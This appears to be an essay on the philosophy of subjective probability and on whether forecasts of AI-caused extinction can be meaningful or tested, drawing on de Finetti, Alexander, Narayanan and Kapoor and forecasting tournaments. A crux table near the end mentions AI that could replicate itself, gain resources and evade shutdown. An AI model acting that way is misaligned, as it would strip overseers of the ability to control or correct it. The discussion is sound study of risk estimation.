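De Finetti (1937), working independently in Italy, defined probability through bets in *La prévision*. A person's probability for an event is the price at which she would willingly either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If that price is 0.30, her probability is 0.3. De Finetti thought there was no objective probability for this number to match. In a 1974 preface, partly reprinted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist*, he grouped objective probabilities with phlogiston, the cosmic ether, fairies and witches. He still thought frequencies were useful,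 and his representation theorem shows how a person with only degrees of belief can learn from them.

The price someone will accept for a bet depends on how much she needs the money as well as how strongly she believes she will win. The American statistician Leonard Savage tried to separate the two in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by starting only from preferences between actions. If a person would rather win a prize if it rains tomorrow than win the same prize if it snows, she considers rain more probable. Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as if she had exactly one set of probabilities, gave each outcome a value, and picked the action with the highest average value. One axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires that if she would prefer an action after learning that it will rain, and also after learning that it won't, she prefers it before she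 knows. Savage's method also assumes that the prize is worth the same to her whatever happens, an assumption that matters a great deal when the event is extinction.

### A sure loss

Degrees of belief have to be consistent with one another. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.6 that a company will release a certain model this year and 0.5 that it won't. She will pay 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if the model comes out, and 0.50 for a ticket that returns 1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays 1.10 in total. Exactly one ticket wins, so she gets back 1 and loses 0.10 whatever the company does.

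Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If her credences were 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would buy the two tickets from her for 0.90 and collect 1. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if the credences add up to 1. The other basic rules of probability follow from similar bets. For instance, if two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other will happen is the sum of their probabilities. Conversely, if her credences obey all the rules, no finite set of bets at her own prices can guarantee her a loss. De Finetti called such credences coherent.

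She could refuse to bet, or become suspicious after buying the first ticket, but Ramsey's diagnosis doesn't require her to lose any money. The two tickets together are certain to return 1, so she is valuing the same thing at 1 under one description and 1.10 under another. This assumes that she values two tickets at the sum of what she would pay for each, which is reasonable for small amounts. But someone could accept all of this and still think that the fault lies in how she sets prices, not in what she believes.

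### An argument without bets

An argument from accuracy answers that objection. Each credence receives a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the company releases the model, the forecaster's total penalty is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.41. The table compares her penalties with those of someone whose credences are each 0.05 lower.

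| Credence in release | Credence in no release | Penalty if released | Penalty if not released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The second pair is closer to the truth either way. The two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them. Moving from a point off the line to the nearest point on it brings her closer to both ends. De Finetti proved the general result that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower penalty in every possible outcome, and that no other set has a lower penalty than a coherent one in every outcome. The philosopher James Joyce based an argument about belief on this result in 1998.

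The argument depends on squaring the distances. If the penalty were the plain distance, both rows would score 0.9 if the company released the model and 1.1 if it didn't, so the incoherent forecaster would have no reason to change forecasts. But under plain distance, someone who believes an event is 60 per cent likely would expect the lowest penalty from stating 100 per cent, whereas under squared distance she would expect it from stating 60. That is a good reason to prefer squares, or another penalty with the same property, though a critic could reply that this reason only works if it already makes sense to believe an event is 60 per cent likely.

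### A bet that nobody could collect

De Finetti's definition of credences as betting prices fails for human extinction. Suppose a ticket pays 100 dollars if AI wipes out humanity by 2100. Someone who considers this 20 per cent likely shouldn't pay 20 dollars for the ticket, or any other amount, because she could never collect. She should also be willing to sell tickets at any price, because she would never have to pay out. Her betting price is therefore zero, and so is everyone else's, which under de Finetti's definition would mean that everyone is certain AI won't wipe out humanity by 2100.

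Reversing the order of payment helps a little. A doubter could give her 100 dollars now, and she could promise to repay 200 in ten years if humanity still exists. If she valued money now and later equally, she would accept whenever she put the chance of extinction within ten years above 50 per cent. But 200 dollars is also what she would owe after ten years on an ordinary 100-dollar loan at about 7.2 per cent interest, so she might accept just because she needs the money now.

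Savage's method has the same trouble, since no prize keeps its value when nobody is alive to enjoy it. Choices between precautions work better. An official might have to choose between two programmes that cost the same, one that would remove the risk of extinction from AI this century and one that would remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction from an asteroid. If she chooses the one for AI, she evidently considers AI more than 0.1 per cent likely to cause extinction this century. Varying the asteroid risk until she was indifferent would reveal her probability for extinction from AI. This method needs no prize, and she doesn't have to decide how bad extinction would be, because it is equally bad in both cases. But real programmes never remove a whole risk, so real spending gives only loose bounds on what the people who approve it believe.

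A forecaster can estimate her credence in extinction without staking anything by comparing it with a lottery. She imagines an urn with 100 balls, some of them red, and asks whether extinction is more or less likely than drawing a red ball. If she can't choose between them when five balls are red, her credence is about 5 per cent. This method relies on her reporting her own state of mind correctly. She may also find that she can't choose for any number of red balls from two to fifteen, in which case a range might describe her credence better than a single number.

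The accuracy argument also holds, because a credence can be near to or far from the truth even if nobody is left to calculate the penalty. In 1937 de Finetti thought it obvious that bets reveal probabilities, but he later preferred to measure them with penalties of this kind. So the impossibility of collecting a bet on extinction is a serious problem for defining degrees of belief by betting, but it gives no reason to think that people can't have degrees of belief about extinction.

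### Alexander's case for using numbers

None of this shows that people should state such credences as percentages. Scott Alexander gave five arguments for doing so in his blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024). One of his examples is the chance that AI destroys humanity this century.

He first argues that numbers are convenient. A team of engineers might report that a landing on Mars before 2050 is "very unlikely", but the same words describe a landing on Pluto or in the Andromeda galaxy. Space agencies might want to act differently on a 5 per cent chance than on a 25 per cent chance, and a scale from 0 to 100 lets the engineers say which they mean. This is a good reason to express an opinion as a number rather than an adjective, but it doesn't show that the opinion is worth having.

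Alexander argues that probabilities don't describe how much a person knows, in reply to the complaint that a number suggests more knowledge than anyone has. He gives three cases in which the chance of heads is 50 per cent: a fair coin, a coin with a suspected bias in an unknown direction, and an unidentified process whose outcomes somebody has secretly sorted into "heads" and "tails". He points out that ordinary language works the same way. People answer "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism or whether drinking monkey blood does, although dozens of excellent studies support only the first answer, and a listener can ask separately how much evidence there is.

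He is right about a single bet, as with the bent coin earlier, but the three cases call for different responses to new evidence. After ten heads in a row, a person who knows that the coin is fair should still say 50 per cent. Someone who began with a uniform prior over possible biases should say 11/12, or about 92 per cent. So when an expert puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, we can't tell how much new evidence should change that estimate unless we also know how firmly the expert holds it.

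Alexander's argument about Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, bears most directly on von Mises. If the team gives a president a 17 per cent chance of impeachment, he argues, that number has properties that 38 per cent would lack. Events they give a 17 per cent chance happen about 17 per cent of the time, other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, and an oil trader who relied on 17 per cent would do better in the long run than one who relied on a random number. If somebody insists that the number isn't really a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

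A frequentist could accept much of this, because the team's forecasts are themselves a long series. A certain share of the events they rate at 17 per cent happen, and that share is a frequency even though each event is unique. It is still doubtful whether a forecast of human extinction belongs in the same series as forecasts about impeachment. This is the reference class problem again, applied to forecasts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among those who doubt that skill at forecasting one kind of event carries over to the other.

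Alexander also rejects the charge that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning, because he sees a probability as the result of reasoning. He compares reporting that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent to reporting that climatologists believe in global warming. A listener learns from either report that well-informed people found certain arguments persuasive, but anyone who wants the arguments has to read them. The comparison is fair in that both are reports of what experts concluded, but climatologists largely agree about global warming, while AI researchers disagree about catastrophe.

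Finally, he responds to people who think AI is too poorly understood for any number. He accepts that probabilities about AI deserve less confidence than probabilities about Mars, but thinks a probability is still the best way to express a tentative opinion. He adds that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 per cent. If this seems absurd, it is because everyone does know something, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

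### Does ignorance mean 50 per cent?

The claim about 50 per cent relies on what the economist John Maynard Keynes called the principle of indifference. Under this principle, a person who has no reason to favour any of several alternatives should give them equal probabilities. But the answer depends on how she divides up the alternatives.

| Alternatives for the next hundred years | Probability of extinction from AI |
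|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity, or it doesn't | 50% |
| AI wipes out humanity, causes a lesser catastrophe, or causes none | 33% |
| AI, a pandemic, a nuclear war or nothing wipes out humanity | 25% |
| AI wipes out humanity in the first decade, the second, and so on up to the tenth, or never | 91% |

A person who knew nothing would have no reason to prefer one list to another, because any such reason would be knowledge. Using only yes-or-no questions doesn't help. If she is equally ignorant about AI, pandemics and nuclear war, she should give each a 50 per cent probability of being what ends humanity. At most one of them can be, so applying indifference consistently in this way leads to a Dutch book, in which she pays 1.50 for three tickets that together return at most 1.

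Quantities on a continuous scale raise the same difficulty. Suppose somebody knows only that the doubling time of AI systems' time horizon is between 100 and 200 days. If she treats every doubling time in that range as equally likely, she gets a 50 per cent chance that it is under 150 days. She could just as well think in doublings per year, which range from 1.825 to 3.65. If she treats every rate in that range as equally likely, the chance of a doubling time under 150 days is 67 per cent. The engineer's uniform prior over failure rates involves the same kind of choice, and for an event with no runs that choice can determine the whole answer.

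The mysterious coin seems to support 50 per cent because, in Alexander's description, somebody has assigned "heads" and "tails" arbitrarily and kept the assignment secret. If that person was as likely to assign them one way as the other, heads has an even chance whatever the underlying process is. Nobody has hidden which outcome is which in "AI destroys the world", so it lacks the symmetry that justified 50 per cent for the coin.

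This weakens Alexander's illustration more than his argument, because he doesn't think anyone is totally ignorant about AI. He starts from the observation that technologies rarely destroy the world, rather than from 50 per cent, and then adjusts upwards because AI seems more dangerous than a typical technology. He is using a reference class, but his estimate depends almost entirely on his judgement of how far AI differs from the class's typical member.

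### Deciding without probabilities

In *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, an episode of their philosophy podcast, Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani replied to all five arguments. They think it is insane for 50 per cent to mean both "equally likely" and "no idea", and that using numbers this way makes communication worse. They also quote an essay on forecasting in the pandemic by Michael Story, who writes that an official facing a new disease needs an explanation of how the virus is likely to spread and what could stop it, not just a percentage.

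They don't defend frequentism. Masrani, whose research is in Bayesian machine learning, had earlier set out his alternative in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* (2020). Critical rationalism, which derives from the philosopher Karl Popper, holds that knowledge grows by guessing and correcting mistakes. To make a decision, a person thinks up possible actions, criticizes them as much as the decision warrants, thinks up new ones in response, and chooses the one that best withstands the criticism. Calculating an average value is one form of criticism, which Masrani accepts where the options and outcomes are well defined and there are many trials, as in a board game.

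Masrani objects to numbers that no measurement or simulation constrains. The philosopher Toby Ord, starting from the views of experts, had estimated a roughly one in two chance that AI would outperform humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines another expert who surveys the same literature and answers 0.00001 per cent. He argues that nobody can learn anything from this exchange, because any number could be defended in the same way, whereas an argument gives the other side something to correct.

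Alexander would probably agree that the number is not an argument. He and Masrani disagree more deeply about whether people need probabilities to act. In an older post, which Masrani quotes, Alexander imagined a president who learns that a flying saucer is about to land. The president has no model of such events, but he alerts the military and not the banana plantations. Alexander concludes that the president must think the visitors are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. Masrani replies that the president simply thought of several actions and discarded the ones that didn't survive criticism.

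Alexander's inference does not follow, because the president might think a request for bananas just as likely as an attack but ignore the plantations because a banana shortage would do little harm. If an alert costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 1,000 units in an attack, ordering it shows only that he puts the chance of an attack above 0.1 per cent, which could mean 1 per cent or 90 per cent.

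Masrani's method has its own difficulty with decisions about quantity. He advises people to keep criticising until one option remains, which is often good advice. When a friend asked him whether to resign, they found other possibilities, such as working part-time, that a calculation with two options would have missed. But suppose a government has to choose between spending one billion and ten billion on protection against AI. A critic will say that ten billion is too much for something so unlikely, and the reply will be that it isn't that unlikely. They are then arguing about how likely it is, whether or not either of them gives a number. Masrani thinks AI risk deserves time and money, because his earlier decision to do nothing didn't survive criticism from Alexander and others, but this doesn't settle how much.

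### Coherent at 0.01 per cent and at 50

Coherence gives critics something definite to look for. Suppose a sceptic says that there is a 0.01 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity this century. Asked about the steps, she gives a 50 per cent chance that somebody builds AI far more capable than people, a 10 per cent chance that such an AI would then try to get rid of humanity, and a 10 per cent chance that it would succeed if it tried. Together these imply

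0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005

or 0.5 per cent, which is 50 times her stated figure, even before adding any other route to extinction. She has made a mistake somewhere. Coherence doesn't determine whether she should raise the total or lower one of the steps.

If she lowers her probabilities for the steps until they match her overall estimate, she can keep that estimate at 0.01 per cent. Another person can be just as consistent with an estimate of 50 per cent. Neither is open to a Dutch book, and neither has credences that another set would beat on accuracy in every outcome. Each would accept a bet against the other if it could be settled.

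New evidence does not necessarily bring their estimates close together. Bayes' rule multiplies a person's odds by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The sceptic's odds are 1 to 9,999 and the other person's are 1 to 1. Suppose they see a warning sign that both consider ten times as likely if extinction is coming as if it is not. The sceptic moves to 0.1 per cent and the other to 91 per cent. Four independent signs of that strength would bring the sceptic to about 50 per cent and the other to 99.99 per cent.

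They also have to agree on how strong the evidence is, which coherence doesn't require. A sceptic who thinks such signs are no evidence either way will stay at 0.01 per cent.

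## Can a stated probability of AI catastrophe be tested?

Two people can both be coherent even if one puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity this century at 0.01 per cent and the other puts it at 50 per cent. Waiting will not do much to settle who was right. If humanity is wiped out, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. If humanity reaches 2100, that outcome will favour the first person by only about two to one, because she gave it a probability of 99.99 per cent and the other person gave it 50 per cent.

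Any useful test therefore has to be indirect. A forecaster can show how she arrived at her number or point to her record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that neither works for extinction from AI. They object to governments basing policy on such forecasts, but not to the forecasts as academic work or as a guide for private companies. They largely agree with Alexander that the probabilities aren't meaningless.

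### Three ways to defend a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic. She can reason from past cases, deduce the probability from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement.

Estimating a probability from past cases requires a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there is never a single correct one, but they think the choice is a bigger problem for some forecasts than for others. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20 per cent depending on which past drivers it counts, which is good enough for selling insurance. In 2015 no country had ever left the eurozone, but someone forecasting whether Greece would leave could still look at failed negotiations or at countries that had withdrawn from international agreements. For extinction from AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species,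 the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps forecasters estimate whether anybody will build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it, the two things they are most unsure about.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them by modeling how the frequency of impacts falls with their energy. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture around the world. For AI, the nearest equivalent is estimates of the computing power a human-level system would need, based on the assumption that it would need about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor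 consider the assumptions behind these estimates far weaker than the ones about asteroids, and even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such a system.

That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In their view, a forecaster's hunch still has to come from past cases or from some theory, even if she can't explain how, and she has to earn people's trust in it with a good record. This has worked well for political events. But a forecaster who has predicted many elections correctly would not convince anyone that aliens will land within a year, because the two subjects have too little in common. They think extinction from AI is just as different from anything forecasters have a record on.

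Reciprocal scoring partly solves a separate problem, the long wait for an answer. It rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, so nobody has to wait for the event. In a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the method assumes forecasters can get closer to the truth by working harder. If there is little evidence, the easiest way to predict what others will say is to adjust the last published median slightly.

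Another argument against using these numbers in policy concerns legitimacy. A government that restricts the open release of AI models harms the people and companies who would have benefited from them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it owes them a justification they can examine, and that "a panel of forecasters felt it was 3 per cent" would not be one, however sincere the panel. Even an accurate hunch would not meet this requirement, but the requirement doesn't apply to a company deciding how to spend its own money.

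### A forecaster who never goes below 1 per cent

Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim about records by calculating how many forecasts it would take to show that one imagined forecaster, F, is better than another, G. Both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports that probability, and G does too unless it is below 1 per cent, in which case G reports 1 per cent.

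The answer depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared penalty from the previous section. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave 80 per cent to an event that occurred scores ln 0.8, or about −0.22, and one who gave it zero scores minus infinity.

Call G's floor ε, here 0.01. On a question whose true probability p is below the floor, F's expected advantage is

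logarithmic: p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

Brier: (ε − p)²

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is about ε²/4 with the logarithmic score and ε³/3 with the Brier score, or 0.000025 and 0.0000003 when ε is 0.01. Chance moves a single score far more, typically by about 0.3, since Narayanan and Kapoor put its variance at about 0.1. Averaging over N questions divides this random error by only √N, so the number of questions needed grows like 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With ε at 0.01, that is about a hundred million questions for the logarithmic score and a trillion for the Brier score.

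These figures are orders of magnitude. With the constants included, F needs about 2 billion questions under the logarithmic score, and 2 trillion under the Brier score, to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring better. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if a forecaster systematically overestimates the risk of rare events, her error is "simply empirically undetectable".

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that F and G forecast different events. In a tournament, forecasters usually answer the same questions, so F and G would get identical scores on the 99 questions in a hundred where they agree, and those scores would cancel out when the two are compared. The number of questions needed then falls to roughly 100,000 with either score, including about a thousand on which they disagree.

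The other assumption is that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This makes rare events scarce among the questions and G's errors small. Half of the events with a true probability below 1 per cent have one above 0.5 per cent, so for those G is wrong by less than a factor of two. Only one question in a million has a true probability below one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a forecaster who says 1 per cent when the true probability is one in a million, but their thought experiment contains almost no questions of that kind.

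### 299 events that never happen

Scoring only the rare-event forecasts gives a very different answer. Suppose a forecaster gave a 1 per cent chance to each of n independent events, and none of them happened. If her forecasts were right, the probability of this is 0.99^n, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. A record of 299 such forecasts without a single event is therefore evidence against the 1 per cent figure at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The same calculation applies to clean test runs of an AI model.

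A Bayesian would reach a similar conclusion. If she started out thinking it equally likely that these events happen one time in a hundred or one time in a million, she would now favour the lower rate by about 20 to 1. If exactly one of the 299 events had happened, she would instead favour the higher rate by about 500 to 1.

The test is good at catching large exaggerations and poor at catching small ones.

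| How often the events really happen | Chance that none of 299 happens |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 200 | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% |

So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that G's record would look almost as good as F's, but wrong that no record could expose someone who overestimates small risks by orders of magnitude. A few hundred well-chosen questions would reveal the error. The same method is less helpful to someone who gives very low probabilities, because she would need about 30,000 independent forecasts without an event to show that 1 in 10,000 isn't too low, and about three million for 1 in a million.

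Even so, no such record could validate or refute a forecast of extinction. The test applies to the average of a group of forecasts, and one member can be very different from the rest. Suppose 298 of the 299 events each have a true probability of 1 in 10,000 and the last has a true probability of 50 per cent. There is a 49 per cent chance that none of them happens. The forecaster would then appear to have exaggerated all 299 risks, although her 1 per cent for the last one was fifty times too low. If the 299 forecasts were about coups, volcanoes and bankruptcies, she might have exaggerated those risks and still be right about AI. Someone has to decide whether AI belongs in the same group, which is the reference class problem again.

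A set of 299 forecasts about AI disasters would be more relevant, but their outcomes would be far from independent. Whether AI disrupts a power grid, an election or a financial market by 2030 depends in each case on how capable AI becomes and how carefully people use it. If progress stalls, it may be that none of these disruptions happen, and the whole record would amount to little more than one observation.

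Anyone who checks forecasts of extinction itself will find that it has not happened, because extinction would leave nobody to check. The early years of a forecast also provide little evidence about its accuracy. A forecast of 3 per cent by 2100, made in 2022 and spread evenly over the period, comes to about 0.04 per cent a year. That forecaster would have given a 99.8 per cent chance of four years without extinction, while someone who saw no risk would have given 100 per cent.

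### Does unreliability favour low estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They write that in parts of the AI safety community, a high estimate has become a way to signal commitment. Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove a bias that most forecasters share.

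Narayanan and Kapoor also think scoring rules push estimates upwards. The logarithmic score penalises a forecast of zero so severely if the event happens that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates has reason to report something near the top of it. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.0001 per cent, 0.01 per cent or 3 per cent. Her median estimate is 0.01 per cent, but she maximises her expected score by reporting the average, about 1 per cent. The average is the correct probability for the event, as it was for the bent coin, although Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median might better express what she believes. The example does show how much her forecast depends on the 3 per cent estimate, which may be the one she knows least about.

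A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty doesn't cut both ways. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. The arithmetic supports the reader. Suppose a sceptic's reasoning leads her to a risk of one in a million. She is 90 per cent sure that the reasoning is sound, and if it isn't, she would put the risk at 1 per cent. Her overall probability is then

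0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or 0.1 per cent, a thousand times her original figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance that she is mistaken. To keep her overall probability close to one in a million, she would have to be more than 99.99 per cent sure of her reasoning, in a field where, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, nobody has a reliable theory.

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the two sides carry different burdens of justification. Some people are urging governments to restrict freedom on the basis of high estimates, so they have to justify those estimates. If anyone demanded restrictions on the basis of low estimates, those would need the same scrutiny. This is a reasonable principle about who owes a justification, but it doesn't make low estimates more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential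 risk. That claim compares two probabilities of an unprecedented event, and their own argument gives no way to check it.

Another commenter questioned what the number measures. Estimates of the risk from asteroids leave out human action. If they included it, the estimated risk might fall to almost nothing because people would deflect the asteroid, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to prepare. There is no obvious way to leave human action out of estimates for AI, since people build the systems, and making them controllable is part of making them sell. The commenter concluded that the probabilistic approach is useless here. A milder conclusion is that a forecaster should say which precautions she is assuming, because an estimate of 2 per cent might mean that the danger is slight, or that it is grave and she expects people to deal with it.

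Ezra Karger, who helped organise the largest forecasting exercise on these risks, defended the numbers on different grounds in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that people who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts, because they assume the risk is large enough to matter, but they rarely state their assumptions. He wanted to make those beliefs explicit, while accepting that the experts and the accurate forecasters might both be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers make beliefs clearer in practice. They mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15 per cent. They would have used that word only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

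### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran Karger's exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Some of the tournament's 169 participants were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or pandemics, and the others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. Participants answered up to 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about 2100, and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading each other.

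On extinction from AI by 2100, the results were as follows, according to Narayanan and Kapoor.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', and forecasts also varied widely within each group. The highest quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more and the lowest quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less, so the two quarters differed by a factor of at least 48.

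*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, despite the incentives. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons participants gave for their forecasts and found few quantitative models, especially for what would happen once powerful AI existed. One participant might imagine AI cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold, while another might imagine it leaving Earth for resources in space.

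Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they would trust the superforecasters more if they had to choose, because earlier research had found that trained generalists predict better than specialists. They could not yet check this against the tournament.

### What the first answers showed

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields had been almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

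This equality did not hold for AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress. The first three are standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
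| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts had given each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1 if the questions were independent. But all four outcomes are explained by AI improving faster than expected, so the strength of the evidence is probably much closer to that of a single question.

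The experts had also expected faster change in climate technology than the superforecasters had, but there the experts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. One possible explanation is that specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and that in AI this happened to be right.

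Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. These rules can't predict a break from past patterns, so their success over three years isn't a reason to rely on them for the rest of the century.

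These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimates, since the superforecasters had the worse record on AI. They support the larger claim that short-run accuracy can't show which long-run estimate is right. The Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their forecasts of long-term risk. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not differ systematically in their views about extinction.

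A correlation near zero might mean that short-run skill is irrelevant to long-run risk, but the test was weak. Only 38 questions had answers, far fewer than the 299 needed to check a 1 per cent forecast. Several had nothing to do with AI, and the participants were too similar in skill for differences to show clearly. More questions will be answered in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

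The Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts to forecast AI progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it reported that recent benchmark results suggested the panel's median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the panel from April and May of that year. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job.

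Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting AI milestones is a better use of forecasters' skill than forecasting extinction, because milestones occur often enough to build a track record. The panel and the tournament both support this, since their errors became clear within a few years. A forecaster who learns that she underestimated benchmark scores still has to decide what that implies about the risk of extinction, and people disagree about that far more than about the scores.

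### What would change their minds?

Two people who disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 may still agree about which events in the next few years would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) looked for such events, which they call cruxes. In April and May 2023 they paid 22 people to spend eight weeks debating whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven participants were sceptical of the risk, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other 11 were concerned about the risk, and were experts recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

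The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Some of that fall was unrelated to the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding was not the main obstacle. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments roughly as the other side would have.

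To rank the cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much each participant expected to learn about the risk from the answer to each one. In one of their examples, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28 per cent, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7 per cent. Her uncertainty about catastrophe, measured by entropy, is about 0.722 bits now and will average 0.707 bits after she learns the answer, a reduction of about 2 per cent. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all her uncertainty. The expected reduction in bits is the mutual information, which also measured the epistemic part of the gambler's uncertainty about the bent coin.

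A 2 per cent reduction was typical of the better questions. The table lists some of the events participants considered, all to be settled by 2030. The figures are group medians, and the medians in a row may come from different people, so the numbers don't average out exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Their risk if yes / if no | Concerned: chance of event | Their risk if yes / if no |
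|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% |
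| Most people who have studied alignment agree on a solution in theory | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 25% |

The question about METR was the best short-run question Rosenberg and colleagues found for bringing the two groups closer together. They paired each sceptic with each concerned participant and calculated how far apart each pair would expect to be after learning the answer. For the median pair, the gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5 per cent.

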